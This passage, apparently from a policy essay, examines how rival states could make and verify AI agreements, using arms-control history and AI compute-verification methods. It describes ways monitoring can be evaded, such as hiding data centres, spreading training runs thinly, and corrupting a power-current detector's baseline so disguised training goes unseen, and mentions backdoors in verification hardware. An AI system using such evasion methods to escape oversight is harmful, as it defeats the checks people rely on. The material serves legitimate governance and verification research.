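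The history of oil pollution at sea gives this argument some support. From 1954 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge, but they discharged at least three times the legal limit and sometimes thirty times. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which reduced the oily water that crews had to dump. Ports could refuse a ship that lacked the right certificate or detain it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

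The early agreement was still useful, because the international organisation that ran its failed rules also ran the later, successful ones. But the successful rules took another 24 years, and compliance came only with a serious penalty. It also helped to regulate ships' tanks rather than the dumping itself, since inspecting a tank in port is much easier than catching a crew dumping oil in mid-ocean.

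The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the protocol mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Yet it originally required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out. Restrictions on trade with non-members also made moving production elsewhere less attractive.

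The test ban led to deeper agreements much more slowly. The encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the signatories committed in 1963 to the goal of ending all nuclear tests "for all time". In 1974, the superpowers agreed to limit the size of underground tests. The United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal to extend the 1963 treaty to all tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. Countries adopted a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and the United States has never ratified it. The public had worried about testing mainly because of fallout, so the decline in fallout probably weakened the demand for a full ban. This easing of public pressure gave both superpowers more legitimacy, though they had also done something worthwhile to earn it.

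Events in the years after signing can help show whether a shallow agreement was a first step toward a deeper one or a substitute for it. The shallow agreement probably helped if a deeper one later relies on its inspectors, data or procedures, and probably didn't if the parties met all their obligations on the first day and then resisted every attempt to extend them. Researchers could also compare similar problems to see whether deep agreements come sooner where shallow ones came first. Most AI agreements are too recent to judge this way, but researchers can already check whether the parties have set a date to review the terms and whether anyone is collecting the information that a stricter agreement would need.

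### Giving safety technology to a rival

Some governments have gone beyond limiting themselves and helped a rival become safer. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had an interest in stopping a rogue Soviet officer from starting a nuclear war, and sharing the designs didn't make Soviet weapons more powerful.

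Bucknall and colleagues take this example from *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of when states share nuclear safety technology. Ding argues that sharing depends heavily on how complicated the technology is. The early locks were so simple that Americans could explain the idea without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. By the 1990s the locks were far more sophisticated and closely tied to the design of the warhead. When Chinese scientists asked for help with them, Washington refused. Useful help would have required detailed conversations between the two countries' weapons designers, who had little experience of working together. RAND also concludes from the history of these locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

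The recipient may be suspicious too. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States paid for training and security equipment to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons but didn't hand over its locks, partly because the law limited such help. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

A much larger programme began in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and its nuclear weapons lay in several new countries that had very little money. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to pay for securing and destroying them. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads, destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and improve security at storage sites. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Related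 projects tried to prevent displacement directly by giving former weapons scientists civilian work, so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad.

Russia had already promised many of these cuts in arms treaties, so on a strict view of depth the programme deserves less credit. But Russia in the 1990s could hardly afford to make them quickly or safely. The Chayeses' explanation fits this case well, because American aid removed much of that obstacle. Critics in Congress complained that the aid left Russia with more of its own money to spend on new weapons, and this is difficult to rule out.

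The arrangement lasted only as long as Russia wanted the help. In October 2012 Russia announced that it wouldn't renew the agreement on the existing terms. Russian officials said their country could now pay for the work itself, and they disliked the access and legal protection the Americans had. A narrower agreement replaced it in 2013 and left out the dismantling of missiles. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it ended most of the remaining cooperation on securing nuclear material at its sites. The Americans could no longer see much of how well Russia was guarding that material, but the end of cooperation didn't bring back the missiles already destroyed. Rivals who expect their relations to worsen should therefore do the irreversible work first.

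American and Chinese nuclear scientists also lost much of their official cooperation. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how it began after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was well ahead. An imbalance like this makes cooperation more attractive to the side that is behind and riskier for the side that is ahead. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation that Nunn co-founded. American and Chinese experts still met at the centre for an unofficial dialogue in July 2026, although they can't commit their governments to anything.

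### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues consider which kinds of AI safety research would be least risky for rivals to work on together. They compare four areas:

- verification methods, which check claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used
- protocols, which are shared written procedures, for example for reporting incidents
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software
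- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves

In each area, they ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, advance the rival's in particular, leak sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to cause harm. The table combines the first two questions.

| Area | Advanced capability | Leaked information | Openings for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
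| Verification methods | Usually unlikely, because they confirm claims and don't improve models | Could expose hardware or the security of data centres | A partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance | Well suited |
| Protocols | Minimal when they record shared knowledge | Low if they avoid sensitive details | Little direct danger, though states may bend standards in their own favour | Well suited |
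| Infrastructure | Shared tools may also speed up ordinary AI development | Could expose existing national systems | A partner could misuse computers or insert backdoors | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Methods for getting a model's best performance may help a rival improve it | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Joint tests may require access to models and systems | More challenging |

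The risk varies a lot within each area. Evaluators found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so a testing method can help build a better product. Testing a model for biased answers carries much less risk. Bucknall and colleagues don't want rivals to avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. To guard against hidden backdoors in verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

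A few months earlier, RAND was more cautious, suggesting that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China altogether and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. Both groups favour protocols, but they disagree about technical work on verification. Sheehan, writing in 2026, is more open to technical exchange than RAND.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of each area but leave its specific benefits to later research. Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what all parties already know, so they may also change very little about what anyone does. Work on verification carries more risk, but it could produce something that a deeper agreement would need. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for measuring underground nuclear explosions, which helped them make progress on arms control.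 Of the four areas, verification therefore looks like the best choice for rivals who hope to agree on more later.

### When careful parties slow down and reckless ones don't

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty worry especially that AI development will move to countries outside an agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, acknowledges that if only some developers join, the most careful ones slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. Researchers may move to countries that haven't joined. Firms in those countries can also charge less because they don't pay to comply, and firms elsewhere may then lobby their governments to stay out.

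This objection concerns agreements that some countries refuse to join, but it also applies to a deal between two rivals if the deal slows down the one that keeps it. The problem is more serious when the agreement limits capability. French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere didn't put the superpowers at a disadvantage, because the superpowers could continue developing weapons through underground tests. A country that puts better locks on its warheads loses little if its neighbour doesn't. A developer that reports its accidents gives up some privacy but can continue its research at full speed. A developer that stops training larger models could lose its lead to anyone who carries on. Testing before release falls somewhere in between, since even a few weeks' delay may matter in a close race.

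The MIRI team thinks an incomplete coalition could still work if it controlled something outsiders need. American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in a few factories, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, they could deny chips to everyone else. The team would also impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, destroy hardware. The tanker rules worked in a similar but gentler way, because tankers need to use ports.

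Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group limited to states that rarely have reason to cheat might set and enforce stricter rules than a large group could. They don't know how often states have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

The MIRI team's comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea to show how the world can treat a country that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway and has tested six. Other countries have survived this, whereas the team believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. On that view, a coalition that did only as well as the nuclear treaty would not be good enough.

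## Checking that promises are kept

Even a well-chosen agreement usually leaves at least one party with a reason to cheat. Verification has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but it can do so without catching every violation.

### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Suppose a developer that secretly breaks an agreement gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)G − *p*L on average. Cheating doesn't pay when

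*p* ≥ G / (G + L)

If G is 2 and L is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 20 percent. Inspectors could miss almost four in five violations and still deter a developer that weighs gains and losses this way.

Combining weak inspections also raises the chance of catching a cheat. If two independent inspections each catch 10 percent of cheating, a cheat escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so together they catch 19 percent, just short of the threshold. A third such inspection raises this to 27 percent, which is enough. But the inspections have to be independent, and three teams that visit the same declared data centre are not, because they will all miss the same hidden one.

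L depends on how the other side responds when it catches cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government punished only half of the violations it found, and the cheater otherwise kept its gain, inspectors in this example would have to catch 40 percent of cheating. A larger gain would also raise the threshold. If a secret training run could win a lasting lead worth 72, inspectors would have to catch 90 percent of cheating, and they would have to find the run before the lead became permanent.

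### False alarms

Inspectors sometimes accuse honest parties too. Suppose that 5 percent of parties cheat, and that a test flags 80 percent of the cheats and 10 percent of the honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, it flags 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged parties, about 30 percent, have cheated. A government that ended an agreement as soon as the test flagged its partner would usually be punishing a partner that had kept its word.

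A second, independent test of everyone flagged would leave 32 cheats and nine or ten honest parties under suspicion, so about 77 percent of those flagged twice would be cheats. But the two tests together would catch only 64 percent of all cheats. The second test helps much less if an honest developer sets off both for the same reason, such as an unusual but legal computing job.

When only two rivals are involved, the 5 percent is one side's estimate, before any alarm, of the chance that the other is cheating. A government that starts at 50 percent would correctly conclude from the same alarm that there is an 89 percent chance its rival is cheating. The two sides can therefore look at the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about whether anyone broke the agreement. It helps if they agree in advance on how they will investigate an alarm.

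### When proving compliance helps an attacker

Inspectors could make fewer mistakes of both kinds by looking more closely, but they would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, the secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices it with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides S, the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer this saving as a reward for compliance. The other state keeps its promise if

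*d*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ *d*λW − *k*

*d* is the discount factor, as before, and W is how much better off the state would be with its new weapons than if it faced punishment for cheating. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.9, S is 2, W is 5 and *k* is 0.1. If the secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the watching state must notice just over 10 percent of failed efforts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, it must notice about 31 percent, so it has to watch a rival more closely when the rival is likely to succeed sooner.

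Spies and satellites may be enough to check whether a state is keeping its promise not to arm. If they aren't, the state can let inspectors in. In the model, if inspectors learn only whether the state is arming, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get only what it could have got by arming without a deal, and a deal saves both sides the expense.

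Inspections are difficult when inspectors also learn where a state is weak. The inspections must then reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking. If proving compliance requires more openness than is safe, no deal can work. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. One explanation is that inspections could also have exposed how Saddam Hussein was protected. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded him, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded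 in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would show how unprepared it was. The Admiralty admitted in a 1932 paper that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. This kind of monitoring missed the excess size of the carriers and cruiser described earlier. The Admiralty accepted that spies might miss a small excess, because it expected to notice a large one.

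In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories. A second round of talks succeeded after the United States devised a narrower scheme. Inspectors would watch one missile factory with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Both sides knew that the scheme might miss some violations.

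By then the Soviet Union also had new leaders, who decided that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued in a book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or by unrest can make arms control possible. If so, better sensors alone may not have been enough.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that an honest state never sets off an alarm. If false alarms were possible, inspections would look even riskier, because a mistake could give the inspecting state an excuse to use what its inspectors had learned.

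Inspectors at an AI data centre might see a developer's training methods, its customers' data, weaknesses in its security and the weights of its models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that stole the weights would have the whole model at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from other sensitive sites where possible. That would make inspections safer, but only if governments do it before they want an agreement.

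### Telling forbidden uses from permitted ones

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It assesses 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military use from their civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection exposes a great deal of other information.

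| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

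The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets weren't, so satellites could tell them apart. For satellites themselves, the distinction became harder to make. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

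Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join satellites in what they call the dead zone, and conclude that attempts to control it face insurmountable problems. The military purpose of an AI system may be visible only in its code, and a state that showed this code to a rival might also reveal the workings of many of its other systems.

This is a strong argument against an agreement that allows civilian AI and forbids military AI, but a much weaker one against an agreement that limits both, because an inspector who checks that no training run exceeds a certain size doesn't need to know what the model is for. Harack and colleagues are also more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe because they think computers could check a rival's computations and report only whether the rival followed the rules. Much of the disagreement is about whether two hostile states could ever trust such computers.

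### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone that states agreed to limit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it gave members no right to inspect one another. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

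The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether this was true. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, some 20 years after the convention opened for signature.

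The convention required little of the United States, which had already given up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union gained a great deal, because it could present itself as a responsible signatory while its main rival was no longer developing such weapons. In the inspection formula, *p* was low, and the veto also kept *L* low.

Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft because it thought the inspections would miss cheats and put military and commercial secrets at risk. The trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe here because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment.

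### Rivals testing their methods together

The superpowers did better with underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they had agreed to limit them to 150 kilotons, but they could estimate the size of each other's explosions only from seismic waves recorded far away. Explosions of the same size send out stronger waves in some types of rock than in others. American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while critics replied that the estimates didn't properly allow for the hard rock at the Soviet test site.

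In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions up close, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and measured the explosion's power by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Scientists could then compare this measurement with seismic readings taken far away. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December.

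The experiment didn't limit any weapons, but it gave both sides measurements that neither had to take on trust, and officials learned what it was like to have the other side's scientists on a secret site. A similar exercise for AI could use an ordinary data centre with nothing secret in it, where each country's engineers would try to hide a training run from the other's instruments.

### What inspectors can check about AI

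Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks, and no single method covers them all. Inspectors must check that known data centres obey the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody is hiding one.

| Method | Input | Output | Readiness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips and data centres | Sales records, satellite images, power use, signals from chips | A list of sites and owners | Usable now for large sites | Small or disguised sites go unnoticed |
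| Reporting training runs | A developer's account of its runs, with saved records | A declaration that inspectors can test | Some laws require reports; proof is at the research stage | The developer leaves a run out |
| Confirming a declared workload | Measurements of electricity or network traffic, repeated calculations | An alarm if the work doesn't match | Early experiments | The developer corrupts the comparison or uses other chips |
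| Confidential computing | Code and data inside a protected processor | A signed answer that keeps the rest secret | On sale for ordinary customers; years away for rival states | The hardware has a flaw or a backdoor |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Leads about hidden work | Available now | People stay silent, lie or make mistakes |

### Locating chips and data centres

The supply chain for advanced AI chips has bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. A chip can also help to show where it is by replying to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

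Auditors can also check sites remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs staff around a data centre to look for restricted chips. Such checks would help enforce export controls now and let governments test methods that a wider AI agreement may need later.

Chips that left the factory before anyone tracked them are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at about 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

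Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones are harder to identify. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records can also be ambiguous, because smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power around the clock too.

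All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The MIRI team would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 10,000 of them would reach the lower limit in about three days and the higher one in about eight years. A single container with 100 of them could reach the lower limit in under ten months. A low limit leaves a larger safety margin if it is enforced, but inspectors may be unable to enforce it against chips they haven't already tracked. The MIRI team would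 also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which makes its plan depend heavily on tracking.

### Reporting training runs

Until January 2025, American developers had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and European Union law requires developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁵. These rules show that reporting is practical, but unless someone can check the reports, others have to take the developers' word for them.

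In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check promises about how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, ask the developer which run each snapshot came from, and repeat small parts of that run to check the record.

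Random checks of this kind can work with a small sample. If a secret run uses 5 percent of a developer's chips, inspectors who check 60 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. A developer that spreads a run thinly over time, so that few snapshots record it, would be harder to catch. The checks would also miss any chips that inspectors don't know about.

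Shavit's plan needs changes to chips and their software, and a way to repeat calculations without revealing trade secrets. It was only a design, but many later proposals use parts of it.

### Confirming that the declared workload was the one run

Later work looks for evidence outside the chip, where the developer has less control over it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and the time for all traffic into and out of a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data without changing the code is practically impossible. Inspectors could later ask the developer to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The records would not cover computers outside that data centre, so this method also depends on finding any hidden ones.

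Measuring the current a chip draws can also help reveal what it is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. He recorded the current while the chip was idle, processing prompts or generating answers, and trained a detector to raise an alarm at anything else. He gave the detector no examples of forbidden training.

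Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary answers. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no physical trace for an inspector to find afterwards. Kimpson's test addresses this worry by showing that they do leave a trace while they are running.

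A monitor like this can fail without anyone noticing. The detector needs sample recordings of honest work to set how unusual the current must be before it raises an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector completely missed a run in which training shared the chip with ordinary work. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught training that was more obvious, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the problem. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must watch the recordings being made and regularly test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

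Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson compares with his own, used examples to teach programs to recognise training. The programs were right 97 and 98 percent of the time, but detection fell to between 43 and 88 percent against some disguises they hadn't seen before. One of the studies brought detection back to at least 98 percent with a second test. Kimpson didn't try the disguise that had caused the most trouble, and his cheats didn't adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state would.

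Kimpson's results are promising, but they come from one GPU and a model thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. If 10,000 GPUs each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour, although that rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little evidence to estimate it. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson would treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

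### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and signs a statement about which program it ran. An inspector could use this method to check a developer's training records and learn only whether the training stayed within the agreed limit. Companies already sell versions of this technology to protect customers' data.

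Rival states need much stronger guarantees, because each will distrust hardware the other designed. Harack and colleagues suggest building a data centre that both sides have inspected down to the hardware and code, and installing simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. They judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. Even so, the devices can't monitor undiscovered sites, and five years is a long time in AI development.

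Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and have the chips themselves enforce the rules. Ammann helped design a secure processor that would monitor what goes in and out of a chip and block forbidden work, such as training that continues before the model has passed a required test. It would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. An agreed group of countries would have to approve any change to the rules, and the design would be public so anyone could look for flaws.

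Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. These chips would also openly contain the kind of off switch that Pakistani officials feared in American nuclear locks. Washington and Beijing would each need to be confident that the other couldn't use the switch alone.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that would let a developer prove a claim about its model, such as that the model meets an agreed standard, without revealing anything else. They would reduce the need to trust a processor, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledge that the proofs currently require far too much computing power for all but narrow uses in AI.

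### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can report things that no sensor would detect. The United States discovered parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected, and the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik did more to expose his country's biological weapons programme than the Biological Weapons Convention did. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence.

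The more people know about a secret project, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 100 people has a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, while one known to ten has less than a 10 percent chance. In reality the chances aren't independent, because a state that frightens one engineer into silence probably frightens the others too. A small team that relies on AI for much of its work would be harder to expose this way.

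Witnesses can also be wrong. Before the 2003 war, an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile germ laboratories, and American officials repeated it publicly. Testimony therefore works best as a reason to investigate, preferably with a method that doesn't depend on the same witness.

### Promises that remain hard to check

A promise not to use a model in military planning is among the hardest to verify. Sensors might show that a military data centre ran a certain model, but the calculations look much the same whether an officer asks about moving food or choosing targets. The army would have to expose its plans to prove which it was. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as only slightly verifiable today and expect limited improvement after five years of work. Weapons are also hard to check because they move around and may operate far from any inspector.

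Nobody can reliably detect a better algorithm in a rival's laboratory. Researchers may need only modest computing power to find one, and they can keep it in their heads. Better algorithms also make satellite monitoring of computing sites less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 370 in three years. A satellite would probably detect a site with 10,000 chips but miss one with 370. Monitoring where AI researchers work might give some warning, but it would intrude on many people who had done nothing wrong.

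Internal deployment is hard to monitor even in data centres that inspectors know about. A company may use a powerful model for its own research long before the public hears of it. A sensor on the power supply probably couldn't distinguish answers for employees from answers for customers. Network records might show that most of the answers never leave the company, but that can have innocent reasons. A resident evaluator or an employee who is free to speak would be more likely to know what the model is doing.

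Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't check capabilities, they should agree on rules about behaviour instead, since others can often see the effects of behaviour. For instance, a ban on AI-run cyberattacks against hospitals doesn't require anyone to inspect a model. They admit that states can then respond only after the damage is done. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to prevent violations because a single catastrophe could make later punishment pointless. Rules on behaviour are therefore better suited to harms that a country can survive and trace to the culprit.

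## Making concessions in stages

A party that can't check a promise well can limit its loss from any one betrayal by making its own concessions in stages. This also lets each side learn something about the other while little is at stake.

### Small instalments

The economist Thomas Schelling explained staged concessions in 1960 with two imaginary donors. Each promises a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives as much. Whoever pays first may be cheated, so perhaps neither pays. But if they take turns paying, say, $10,000 at a time, neither risks more than $10,000. A donor who stops paying saves one instalment and loses all the matching payments still to come.

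When two sides make concessions in stages, a strictly rational party will skip the last one because no later concession depends on it. A partner who foresees this will skip the one before, and so on back to the first. Making the last concession small reduces the temptation, but the exchange continues mainly because each side thinks the other may sincerely want the deal, or hopes to make another one later.

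Dividing a deal into steps also creates more occasions for a quarrel. Schelling observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party may refuse to concede on one issue because conceding would change how its opponent sees it in their other negotiations, and this can happen at every step.

### Steps without an agreement

If rivals can't agree on a first exchange, one of them can start alone. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States announce a conciliatory step and invite the Soviet Union to match it. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large and indisputable enough to convince Moscow that something had changed. Washington would take a bigger step if Moscow responded with a comparable one, and could reverse its own step if Moscow did not.

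President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book, announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere on 10 June 1963. Khrushchev dropped his demand for a complete test ban three weeks later, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed. According to the Belfer Center, the two sides also matched each other's cuts to defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* credits George H. W. Bush with later using the same approach. In September 1991 Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later.

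It is hard to tell how much these gestures achieved by themselves. Kennedy gave up little at first by halting atmospheric tests, because the United States had finished a long series of them the previous autumn. Both leaders had also come close to nuclear war over Cuba and had other reasons to want a treaty.

### How fast the stakes can rise

Starting small is dangerous because an exploiter can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship in which one party sets the size of each step and the other either cooperates or betrays the first. Some partners would cooperate forever on the right terms, while others will betray sooner or later, and the first party can't tell which kind it has.

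Suppose an exploiter earns 1 per quarter by keeping a full-sized deal, or 20 once by betraying it, which ends the deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal forever is worth only 10, so the exploiter will betray it at some point. At a tenth of the full stakes, betraying the deal earns 2. If the exploiter waits one quarter, it earns 0.1 now and can betray at next quarter's stakes. Waiting is better if those stakes are above about 10.6 percent of the full deal.

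To make this exploiter reveal itself early, the stakes therefore can't rise by more than about 5.6 percent a quarter. At that pace, going from a tenth of the deal to the whole deal takes nearly eleven years, which is too slow to be much use for AI.

A risk of sudden breakthrough makes the exploiter less willing to wait. The 50 percent chance per quarter used earlier lowers the effective discount factor to 0.45, so the stakes can double every quarter without tempting the exploiter to delay its betrayal. But the risk also turns more parties into exploiters. Keeping the deal forever is now worth only 1.8, so any party that could gain more than that from a betrayal will eventually commit one.

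*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who can revise their plans along the way, while the companion model in *Starting Small and Commitment* lets them bind themselves to a schedule. Honest partners and exploiters can be told apart quickly under a binding schedule. This takes longer when plans can be revised, because everybody wants to speed up after several good steps, and an exploiter who expects this has a reason to be patient. In both models, honest partners can eventually cooperate however suspicious they were at the start.

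### When a cooperative step proves something

A step is informative only if an exploiter would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model with two steps and simple payoffs.

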